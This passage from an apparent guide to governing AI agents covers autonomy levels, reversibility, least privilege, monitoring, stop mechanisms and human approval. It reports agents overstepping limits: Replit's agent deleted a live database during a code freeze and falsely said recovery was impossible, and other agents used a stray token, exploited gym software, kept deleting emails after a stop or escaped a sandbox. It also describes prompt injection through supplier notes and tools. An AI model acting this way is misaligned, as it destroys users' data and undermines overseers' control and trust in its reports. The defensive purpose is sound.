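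Several of these factors count against the refund agent, but IMDA gives no scores or weights, so the shop cannot tell from the list whether the total risk is too high. The list is more useful for redesigning the task. For example, the shop could show the agent only the order in dispute instead of the customer's whole purchase history. Some risk will remain after any redesign, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it can tolerate it.

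IMDA describes its list as incomplete, and it leaves out an important factor, which is whether anyone can check the agent's output. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this verifiability and define it by the difficulty and cost of validating a result. Software can check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs expensive human review or a high degree of trust. A single task can include some judgements that are easy to check and others that are hard. An employee can confirm in a minute that the shop delivered a kettle 12 days ago, but may never find out whether the customer dropped it. Reviewing a sample of the agent's decisions would therefore catch errors about dates much more reliably than errors about who caused the damage.

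### Testing whether an action is reversible

A reversible action is one whose effects people can fully undo with acceptable effort and expense. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An action with an undo button may meet only the first two requirements.

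One proposal sorts actions into five classes and suggests a level of autonomy for each. An agent may act alone when its action has no outside effect. It may act and then notify someone when it can restore the earlier state exactly. It should ask first, or draw on a budget approved in advance, when a further action can put things right at a known, limited cost. It should ask every time when recovery needs a person or an outside process, and it should never act alone when the effect is irreversible.

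The two possible refund errors fall into different classes. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the shop can usually pay later and apologise. If it wrongly pays, the shop may need the customer's help to recover the money, so under this scheme the agent should ask before every payment. That seems excessive for a $60 kettle. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity. A shop can reasonably let an agent make small payments it could afford to lose, but it should call them affordable losses, because calling them reversible would mislead people about the consequences of making 600 of them.

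Organisations also misjudge whether an action can be reversed when they look only at their own records. Suppose the agent tells a customer that the shop has approved a refund and that they can throw the kettle away. The customer does so and buys another. The shop can cancel the payment and delete the message, but the customer no longer has the kettle and has spent money because of the promise. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

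Employees may also rely on an agent's messages. In March 2026 The Information reported that an agent at Meta had posted technical advice on an internal forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could access systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. Deleting the post would not have undone what the employee had already changed, even though a forum post could be classed as reversible because its author can delete it.

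Undoing an action can also cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the copy saved before the program's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A more careful method removed only the program's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when they were on the same line. These were small, constructed tests, but the shop could lose today's orders the same way if it restored yesterday's customer database to remove an agent's mistakes.

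The cost of undoing an action also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible if it can be undone within a given budget. A shopping agent could then add items to a basket freely, but might need approval to place an order that would be expensive to return. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates reversible actions from those that people can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken notification and then a cancellation. It warns against interfaces that mislead users into thinking everything can be fully undone.

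People applying these classes will often disagree. When Sufi, with suggestions from an AI system, reviewed 148 of the draft ratings in his and Waghmare's catalogue of agent tools, he agreed with only 75 and gave stricter ratings in 67 cases. Disagreement could arise over access requests, for example, which Dayos treats as fully reversible, while Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access among the actions that are hard to recover from. An engineer can withdraw someone's access in seconds, but that person will still know what they read. Before granting autonomy because an action can be undone, an organisation should test the undo procedure and ask who might have seen or used the result in the meantime.

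### Setting the permitted autonomy

Once the capability cap and the risks are established, ExxonMobil's reviewers ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of autonomy. They consider possible harm, reversibility, accountability and ways to limit damage. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If it is still too high at level 1, where the process ends, the team must redesign the application before using it. The paper leaves the most difficult part, defining acceptable risk, to each company's existing questionnaires, so an organisation that copies the method must supply its own definition.

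The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is especially important. At level 3, an action needs human approval unless someone can reverse it or the company can limit the harm another way. At level 4, the agent may take consequential or even irreversible steps without approval, so safety depends much more on the goals and limits people set beforehand. ExxonMobil expects most real applications to stay at levels 1 to 3. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, similarly recommends that most enterprises begin with agents that only provide information or need approval before acting.

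ExxonMobil holds the data-repair system at level 3 even though it has level 4 capability. An ungoverned repair job could corrupt later data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste computing resources, so a supervisor approves consequential repairs and can intervene. Staff can check the system's results against reliable data and reverse its repairs, which counts in its favour. But a repair is easy to reverse only until other systems have used the faulty data, so approval has to come before then. ExxonMobil also considers level 2 workable, with the system recommending repairs and people making them, and could move between the two levels without reassessing the system's capability.

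The second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It searches databases, reads equipment drawings and runs sizing calculations. It has level 3 capability, since it can plan and use tools but sends each question to one specialist agent instead of planning how to reach an open-ended goal. ExxonMobil permits only level 2 autonomy, so engineers make all consequential decisions. It sets this limit because engineers have no independent source for checking the system's conclusions, and physical actions are largely irreversible. For example, nobody can undo a poor choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

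Keeping the adviser at level 2 prevents it from acting on a bad conclusion, but an engineer may still act on one. ExxonMobil relies on the engineer's experience to catch bad advice, and that check is weakest where conclusions are hardest to verify. The company adds automated physics checks and other fixed tests, and may later move individual tasks to level 3 if the tasks are reversible and the tests prove good enough.

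ExxonMobil put both systems one level below their caps, although its method doesn't require a gap. The paper presents the two deployments as evidence that the method manages risk effectively, but it reports no outcomes, such as error rates or incident counts, and no comparison with the same systems at another level. The cases do show that reviewers can apply the method to real systems and give specific reasons for the result.

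If the shop's refund agent can investigate and pay a claim by itself, its capability is at least level 3. Requiring approval before every payment at first would put its permitted autonomy at level 3 too, and would follow IMDA's advice to require approval for payments.

### Recording the decision

The World Economic Forum playbook turns the decision into a document called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It has seven sections:

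- the agent's purpose and limits
- the workflow, users, systems and data involved
- what it may do, and which events need a check
- how technical controls enforce those limits
- the evidence needed for release or more authority
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- approvals and review dates

The third section includes a register of consequential events. For each event, the organisation records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check applies, who approves it and where difficult cases go. The shop's entry for refunds might read: "Money leaves the business and is hard to recover. The customer service lead approves each payment. Suspected fraud goes to the finance manager." An entry this specific makes it possible to check whether the shop follows its rule.

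Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow. If the shop also uses its refund agent for warranty claims, it needs a second profile. The profile also states what would take the agent outside its intended use, so that a team can't quietly add account closures later. When one agent calls another, the second may use only permissions that both hold.

The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners and reports no test of whether the profile reduces harm. Completing all seven sections in detail would be excessive for a small internal tool, and the playbook allows organisations to match the detail to the risk. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD similarly gives agents with little agency a light review and requires further assessment and testing for those with more.

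### Where the schemes disagree

Among these schemes, TrustX comes closest to producing an automatic answer. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people it could affect. An agent goes in Tier 3, the highest risk tier, if it scores any 3 or if its user has only the observer role described by Feng and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also average the scores, but the average never changes the tier, because a single 2 is already enough for Tier 2 and the average is 1 if every score is 1.

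The following table applies the schemes to three tasks. The first comes from an IMDA case study of Bank of Singapore, where an agent reads clients' financial documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. Staff must approve the memo.

| Task | ExxonMobil's permitted level | IMDA risk factors | World Economic Forum profile | TrustX tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a wealth memo for bank staff | 2 | Sensitive data, but no power to decide | Drafting permitted, accepting clients prohibited | 3 |
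| Pay refunds up to $100 without approval | 3 if supervised, otherwise 4 | Payments, personal data and messages from strangers | Permitted to $100, conditional above it | 2 or 3 |
| Sort messages overnight with nobody watching | 3 if staff can reverse it and review it later | Simple task, but messages from strangers | Sorting permitted, replying prohibited | 3 |

The results for the bank memo are compatible because ExxonMobil's number measures how freely an agent can act, while TrustX's measures how much control the system needs. An agent with almost no freedom can still need strict control of its data. TrustX puts the memo agent in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data, regardless of how little it does with them.

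The refund agent's tier depends on how a reviewer reads TrustX. Liu and colleagues put a typical transaction agent in Tier 2, scoring it 1 for both its authority to act and its reversibility. But under their written criteria, an agent that only reads or advises scores 1 for authority, while one with full authority to execute transactions scores 3. A reviewer who applies the criteria literally could also give any customer-facing agent a 3 for the scale of possible harm. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective. The difference between tiers is large here because the controls they recommend for Tier 3 include outside validation and regulatory reporting.

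The message sorter shows the problem with letting one score decide an agent's tier. It scores 3 for working without real-time oversight, which puts it in the top tier with surgical robots, although its worst routine mistake is to put a complaint in the wrong queue. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of safe features should offset a dangerous one, and that a strict result gives teams an early warning. That is a good reason to investigate every 3. But none of their seven sample agents falls in Tier 1, and a scheme that puts so many agents in its upper tiers gives an organisation little help in choosing where to start.

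The disagreements are still useful if the organisation asks which feature produced the high rating and whether it can remove that feature. The shop could run the sorter during working hours, when someone can watch it. The bank can't take regulated data out of a memo about a client's wealth, so it has to protect the data and leave the decision to its staff.

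## Permissions, monitoring and recovery that must work first

Once an organisation has decided what an agent may do, it has to enforce that decision. A written rule that the customer service lead approves each payment has no effect if the payment system accepts the agent's instructions without that approval. The organisation needs controls to prevent forbidden actions, and to detect and repair harm when prevention fails. It should test each control, because several recent failures happened to people who thought they were protected.

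### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

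The warnings failed because they were only text for the model to read. The agent could still send commands to the live database, since Replit used one database for both the development and live versions. SaaStr's team hadn't realised this, and found no way to enforce a freeze in Replit's product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, and the company began separating the two databases that weekend. Masad also announced improvements to data restoration and a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr believes separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that a planning-only mode would enforce a freeze.

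When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is model output and can be as wrong as any other output. The consultancy Bain, which also discusses this case, recommends checking the systems an agent touched instead of relying on its account.

### Identity and access

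Each agent needs its own identity, meaning an account and keys that no employee or other agent uses. If the shop's refund agent uses an employee's login, the shop can't tell their refunds apart, and can't cut off the agent without cutting off the employee. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends keeping a register of approved agents, refusing any agent or key that isn't on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running.

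To test this, the shop can pick ten recent refunds from the payment system and ask someone to find out which agent or employee made each one, and on whose authority. It should then revoke the agent's key and confirm that the agent's next request fails while employees can still work.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Appendix A of the guidance, a list of 18 security prerequisites, recommends limiting access to exact resources, operations and timeframes, and replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If part of a job needs extra access, the agent should lose it as soon as that part ends. The refund agent, for example, might get a 15-minute credential that only lets it read one order and refund it once.

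Appendix A covers only the design and development of agents. It includes incident planning but leaves out stopping an agent and restoring data, which the guidance discusses elsewhere. Many of its items are tasks for the developer, so a shop that buys its agent can best use the appendix as a list of questions for the supplier.

One of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios shows how an agent can misuse access without any technical break-in. A company gives an agent that installs software patches permission to change files across its devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Either narrower access or a check on the employee's authority to delete the logs would have prevented the loss. A refund agent needs the same kind of check, because it can open records that the customers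 writing to it cannot.

An agent may also use credentials that nobody meant to give it. Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, says that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups of the storage volume that held it. The agent did this with a single command, in nine seconds. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, explains that the agent had found a long-lived token, a kind of digital key, on disk. The token worked for the whole account, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Railway later recovered the data.

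To test least privilege, a tester should first search the agent's working environment for any passwords or keys the agent could find. The tester should then use each credential directly to attempt a list of forbidden actions, such as changing a customer's bank details, and repeat the attempts after the credential should have expired. The systems that carry out those actions should reject every attempt. Asking the agent to try is a weaker test, because the model may refuse on that occasion even though the credential works.

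### Isolation and limits on spending

Isolation keeps an agent in an environment with no route to systems outside its task. It would have prevented the Replit deletion, and it also contains attacks, because an intruder who takes over one agent can't easily move to the next. A tester can check it by trying to reach the live database, the internet and other agents from inside the agent's environment. The tester should use the same tools as the agent, since blocking the web browser does little if the agent can open a connection by running code.

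Even careful isolation can fail. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how models that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. The models then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the solution to their test. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the case doesn't show how likely an ordinary refund agent is to escape. But testers can check only the escape routes they think of, which is why the agencies recommend several overlapping controls.

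Limits on spending and rate reduce the damage from an agent that is acting within its permissions. The shop needs a limit on the total it refunds each day as well as on each refund. Suppose genuine refunds come to about $9,000 a day and the payment system stops paying at $12,000. The two-day run of wrong refunds described earlier, which could have reached $60,000, would then cost at most $24,000, including any genuine refunds. A bad batch of kettles could push genuine claims over the cap, so claims above it should go to an employee instead of being refused automatically.

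The agent's own running costs need a cap too. In another scenario from the agencies' guidance, agents keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Bain recommends hard limits on spending, running time and how many tools an agent can use in a row. To test such limits, the shop can submit refunds just below and just above each one, split a $150 claim into two of $75, and run two copies of the agent at once. If each copy has its own $12,000 daily allowance, the real cap is $24,000 a day.

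### Breaking the procurement attack

In the procurement scenario described earlier, an attacker exploits an agent's broad access through a minor tool. The agencies call this a "confused deputy" pattern because the attacker gets a trusted agent to do what the attacker could not do directly. Several controls in their guidance could work together to interrupt the attack.

| What happens | What would break the chain |
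|---|---|
| The organisation grants broad access and checks it only at the start | Grant access per task, and check authority at every request |
| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs | Make each agent verify who sent a message, whether anyone altered it and whether it is recent |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent | Allow only approved versions of tools, and check what they send back for hidden instructions |
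| The attacker gains the agent's full access through the tool | Isolate the tool and give it separate, narrower credentials |
| The attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments | Check the authority of whoever made the request, give the two jobs to different agents, and require a person's approval |
| The logs look legitimate, so nobody notices for some time | Record which tool and request led to each action, and compare payments with signed contracts |

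Restricting access at the start helps most because it reduces what an attacker can gain at every later point. But a procurement agent needs access to some contracts and payments to be useful, and an attacker who compromised a tool could still misuse that access. Letting an agent change a supplier's bank details but not approve payments helps, because a theft requires both.

The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often each control would hold. An organisation can find out more by giving a security tester control of one minor tool in a test copy of the system and seeing how far the tester gets. If the tester reaches a payment, the organisation can see from the record of the attempt which controls failed. If a single control stops the tester, it is worth switching that control off and trying again, because the controls behind it have not yet been tested.

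### Logs the agent cannot alter

An organisation that discovers a wrong payment needs a reliable record of how it happened. An agent that can write to its own log can also damage it, whether by mistake or because an attacker has told it to. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. The software that passes the agent's requests to other systems can write the log instead and send it to separate storage.

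A tester should try to change and delete a log entry using the agent's credentials, and both attempts should fail. The shop should also compare the number of refunds in the payment system with the number in the log for the same week. If the payment system shows 1,412 and the log shows 1,398, the agent has made 14 refunds by some route the shop isn't recording. Bain thinks someone who isn't an engineer should be able to reconstruct events from the log. The shop can check this by giving a manager one refund number and asking them to work out from the log what happened.

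### Monitoring the agent while it works

Live monitoring is meant to catch problems as they develop, but the shop also needs logs to work out afterwards what happened. For each refund, it should record the time, the agent's identity and model version, the customer's request, the records and tools the agent used, the amount, the rule or person that authorised it, and the payment system's confirmation. The agencies also recommend recording the agent's internal reasoning, its use of memory and any changes to its permissions. The reasoning may help explain a mistake, but the agencies warn that some AI systems misrepresent their actions. If the reasoning conflicts with the payment system's record, the shop should trust the payment system.

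Some events should trigger an alert every time, such as an attempt to change bank details, a second refund on the same order, or an agent reporting a payment that the payment system doesn't show. Other events, such as denied actions, matter only when there are many of them. In the simulation described earlier, software denied a refund agent 312 actions over 200 requests, so an alert for every denial would have overwhelmed the person on duty. A better rule would send an alert when denials reach three times their usual hourly rate. The shop has to start with fixed rules because it can't set that threshold until it knows the usual rate.

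Even a good rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is harmful, and a rule pauses 90% of harmful refunds and 2% of harmless ones for an employee to check. The rule's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or monitor notices in time to prevent them, could be as high as 90%. But at 300 claims a day, the employee would check about six harmless refunds daily and a harmful one roughly every four days. That workload may be reasonable, but after dismissing about 22 false alarms, the employee may dismiss the harmful refund too.

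Each alert needs a named responder with the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager. For the most serious alerts, software should pause the agent before contacting the responder. The agencies similarly recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. The shop also has to cover nights and weekends. If nobody is on duty at 3 a.m., the agent can collect photographs and prepare refunds, but it should wait until morning to pay them.

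The best overall measure of monitoring is detection time, which runs from the first harmful action until the organisation notices the pattern and stops it. Suppose an agent makes its first wrong refund at 9:00, an alert goes off at 9:40, an employee reads it at 10:10, and the agent stops paying refunds at 10:15. Detection time is 75 minutes. A dashboard that starts counting at the alert would show 35 minutes and leave out the longest delay, the 40 minutes before the alert.

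The shop can measure how long it takes to detect wrong refunds before anything goes wrong. In a test copy of its systems, it can run a script that uses the agent's credentials to make refunds that break the rules, without telling the person on duty when. One test should make 50 wrong refunds in an hour, and another should make two a day for a month. The burst will probably set off an alert, but the slow pattern may never do so, in which case the shop should record a detection time of more than a month. Leaving that result out of the average would make detection look much faster than it is. The usual remedy for slow patterns is to have employees read a random sample of refunds every week.

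### Why monitoring misses things

The agencies list the size of the logs among several obstacles to monitoring agents. If the agent takes 30 steps on each of 300 claims a day, it produces 9,000 log entries, many of them long passages of repetitive reasoning. The guidance recommends storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose critical information. The shop could keep a short record of every action for years and delete the full reasoning after a few weeks unless an alert or complaint involves that case. It should decide how long to keep the reasoning based on how late complaints arrive, because a customer may not notice a missing refund until the next bank statement.

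Agents also act faster than people can watch. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for any employee reading alerts to respond. Monitoring works well against harm that builds up, such as a run of small wrong refunds, because the organisation can notice the first few and stop most of the rest. It offers almost no protection against a single devastating action, so an organisation has to use access limits, isolation or prior approval for anything that could do serious damage in one step.

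Tools that work outside the monitored system are harder to monitor. The shop can record that its agent sent an address to the courier's software, but it can't see whether that software stored the address, passed it on or emailed the customer. The agencies warn that a faulty tool could leak data unnoticed, and that a compromised agent could use tools to smuggle data out. The shop can log each tool's inputs and outputs, compare its records with the courier's, and send the courier only the data a delivery query needs. It can also send the tool an invented customer's details, including a unique email address. Any message to that address would reveal that someone had used or passed on the data.

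### Stopping the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, while it was deleting emails from her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as writing that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was operating. It stopped once she ended all its processes there.

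A stop command sent as a message depends on the agent reading it and obeying. A reliable stop mechanism works on something the agent doesn't control, such as its credentials, its processes or whether the payment system accepts its requests. Ending the processes may leave behind scheduled jobs or other agents that the agent started, so the shop is safest if it also withdraws the agent's credentials.

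To test the mechanism, the shop can start 20 refunds in a test copy and have the person on duty stop the agent, using the phone or laptop they would have with them at night. The shop should measure how long the payment system keeps accepting refunds, count how many go through after the command, and check an hour later that the agent hasn't restarted. It should also look for half-finished work, because if the agent has paid a customer but not yet marked the order as refunded, whoever takes over may pay again. Bain considers an untested stop no control at all, and adds that a kill switch is useless without signals showing when to use it.

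Someone also has to do the agent's work while it is off. At ten minutes each, 300 claims a day take 50 hours of work, which requires more than six full-time employees. A company that no longer has those employees will hesitate to stop the agent on suspicion alone, so it should decide beforehand which claims can wait and who will handle the rest.

### Restoring what was there before

Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the feature, but according to SaaStr, the agent didn't have access to that documentation. An organisation needs to learn its recovery options before an emergency, from a source other than the agent.

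Teams also need to know what a recovery feature covers. According to Replit's documentation, rollbacks leave the database unchanged by default, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. A team could therefore test the rollback button, see its old code return and wrongly conclude that its data were safe. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through the company's dashboard, but a deletion made through its API took effect immediately. PocketOS's agent used the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions.

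To test restoration, the team should delete data from a test copy by every route open to the agent, then restore it, count the records, compare a few in detail and time the process. It should also check what happened to any orders that arrived after the backup. At least one backup should require credentials that the agent can't obtain, because at PocketOS a single command deleted both the database and its volume-level backups.

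An agent can cause damage in systems that its deployer has no power to restore. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew whose AI assistant handled his gym bookings. The assistant had already exploited a flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the assistant whether it was possible to move him to the top. According to ABC's report, quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the assistant replied that it had tested cancelling the reservation of the person in first place and "it actually went through", which moved Andrew up to third.

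The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved removing the other customer from the gym waitlist and that the agent couldn't reverse it. That customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the list. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's software checked whether users were allowed to book or join a list, but not whether they were allowed to cancel someone else's place.

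Better software at the gym would have prevented the removal, but an organisation can't assume that every outside service its agent uses has proper checks, so it can restrict the agent itself. Software between the agent and the gym could have blocked any cancellation that didn't include Andrew's customer number. Allowing the agent only to read information while answering a question would also have worked, since Andrew had asked only whether the move was possible. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect outside services or other users.

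### Rehearsing an incident

An organisation with a working stop mechanism and good backups can still lose hours if nobody knows who should use them. Appendix A calls for regularly testing incident response plans and the teams that carry them out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says such plans should cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

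To rehearse, the shop could plant 40 wrong refunds in a test copy and give the team only what it would have in a real incident, such as one confused email from a customer. The team has to stop the agent, save the logs before restarting anything, and work out which customers are affected. It then drafts messages to them and decides what the shop can recover. The organisers compare the team's list with the 40 planted cases. If the team finds only 31, the shop would have left nine customers with the wrong refund in a real incident.

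A rehearsal is more realistic if it includes a complication, such as the usual person being on holiday or the agent reporting, as Replit's did, that recovery is impossible. The team should also try contacting its suppliers, because PocketOS got its database back through Railway. The agencies recommend examining the whole system for causes after a real incident. At PocketOS, an investigator who blamed only the model would have missed the token on disk and the interface that deleted data without delay.

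### What a harmless pilot needs

The main body of the agencies' guidance recommends roughly 100 practices, in addition to the 18 in Appendix A. A team planning a two-week pilot to test whether an agent can sort complaints could reasonably object that completing the full list would take longer than the pilot. Such a slow approval process could also push employees towards unofficial agents, as a long ban could.

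The objection is right about pilots that really are harmless. An agent that works on invented customer records, in a separate copy of the system with no live credentials and no outside connection, can't pay a real person or leak a real address. It needs isolation, a cap on running costs and someone who can turn it off, but most other controls would protect things it cannot reach. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC similarly advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they accept before choosing controls.

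But people often misjudge whether a pilot is harmless. SaaStr's team thought it was working on a development database. Yue had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she came to trust it because it worked well there. The pilot did no damage, but it gave her little evidence that she could stop the agent in a real inbox. A team should therefore have to prove that its pilot is isolated before starting it, and add the remaining basic controls before the agent touches anything real.

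Postponing a control is safe only if something forces the organisation to return to it. The simplest method is to withhold live credentials until the tests pass, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to complete them. Some controls have to wait in any case. Alerts based on normal behaviour, for example, need several weeks of real activity, and automatic limits for each part of a task may be impractical until the organisation knows what those parts are.

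The following table applies this approach to the refund agent. An agent that only reads live data does not need the payment limits, but it still needs access controls and logging because it can expose customers' information.

| Control | Before a pilot on invented data | Before any action on live systems | Can wait for a later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | A named owner | Its own account, which staff have tested withdrawing | Cryptographic proof of which code the agent is running |
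| Least privilege | No live credentials within reach | Forbidden actions fail, and credentials expire | Automatic changes in access for each part of a task |
| Isolation | Tested, with no route to live systems | Access only to listed systems and tools | Separate zones for different groups of agents |
| Spending and rate limits | Cap on running costs | Caps on each refund, the daily total and the number of requests | Limits that vary by season or product |
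| Logs | Simple record of actions | Complete record that the agent cannot alter | Advanced search and long-term storage of reasoning |
| Live monitoring | Someone reads the results | Fixed alerts, a person on duty and a measured detection time | Alerts based on normal behaviour, and a second independent monitor |
| Stop mechanism | Someone can end the process | Tested from the duty phone, with a plan for unfinished claims | Automatic switch to a simpler system |
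| Restoration | A way to rebuild the test copy | Successful recovery from a backup that the agent cannot reach | Faster recovery, or recovery of single records |
| Incident response | Someone to call | One full rehearsal | Regular surprise rehearsals that include suppliers |

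## When human approval works and when it fails

Human approval is harder to test than a spending cap, which a tester can check in an afternoon. An employee may catch a wrong refund in the morning and approve an identical one later that day. The shop's plan still relies on human approval in the agent's first stage, when an employee must approve every payment.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough information to recognise a bad request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only this request has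 no reason to refuse it.

One study tested four ways of presenting approval requests on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
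| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory. The shop could improve the request "Refund $60 to customer 4471?" by adding the delivery date, the photograph, any earlier refund on the order and the rule the agent relied on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that requests also state whether the action is reversible.

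Many products fall well short of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 of them to uninformative requests. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

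Better information takes time to read. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 300 refund requests takes nearly three hours. An employee with one hour can spend 12 seconds on each, less than the volunteers typically spent on the bare description.

The approver also has to know the work. IMDA recommends checking that reviewers have the relevant expertise and training them in the agent's typical failures. In one of its case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA teaches recruiters that its agents can misread unusual career paths. Effort and confidence are poor substitutes for this knowledge. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents, and many ran tests and inspected results without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Similarly, a shop employee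 could check the date and amount carefully but miss that the photograph shows a different kettle because they never opened it.

Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. An employee whose manager counts claims cleared per hour may not be able to use that authority in practice. Refusal must also come before the action takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action is notifying people, not submitting to control. The shop can test whether refusal works by rejecting a trial refund and confirming that the payment system doesn't pay it. It should then check that the agent doesn't try to make the same payment another way, such as through store credit. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action, which would block such workarounds.

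### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Even a well-informed, competent employee may approve a bad request because of automation bias or approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many requests that they stop paying attention. Splitting 300 requests among three employees would reduce fatigue, but all three might still defer to an agent that is usually right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. So for large claims, the shop could ask the employee to decide on an amount before seeing the agent's.

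*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic early account of the problem, based on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated work because they thought human operators were unreliable, then asked the same operators to check that the automation was working. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for rare faults was "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms had to do it. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

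Approving refunds is more active than watching a dial, since the employee must answer each request. But if 299 of 300 requests are fine, the employee has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Bainbridge also warned that skills fade without practice. After a year of approving the agent's decisions, an employee may be worse at judging a claim from scratch, and a new colleague may never have learned how. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The shop could do something similar by having each employee settle a few claims a week without the agent.

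Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. These are self-reports and correlations, so they don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they give managers little reason to expect that telling developers about past incidents will do much to improve review. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code did report closer review of several risky types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that such changes give people something concrete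 to check.

### Anthropic's comparison of manual and automated review

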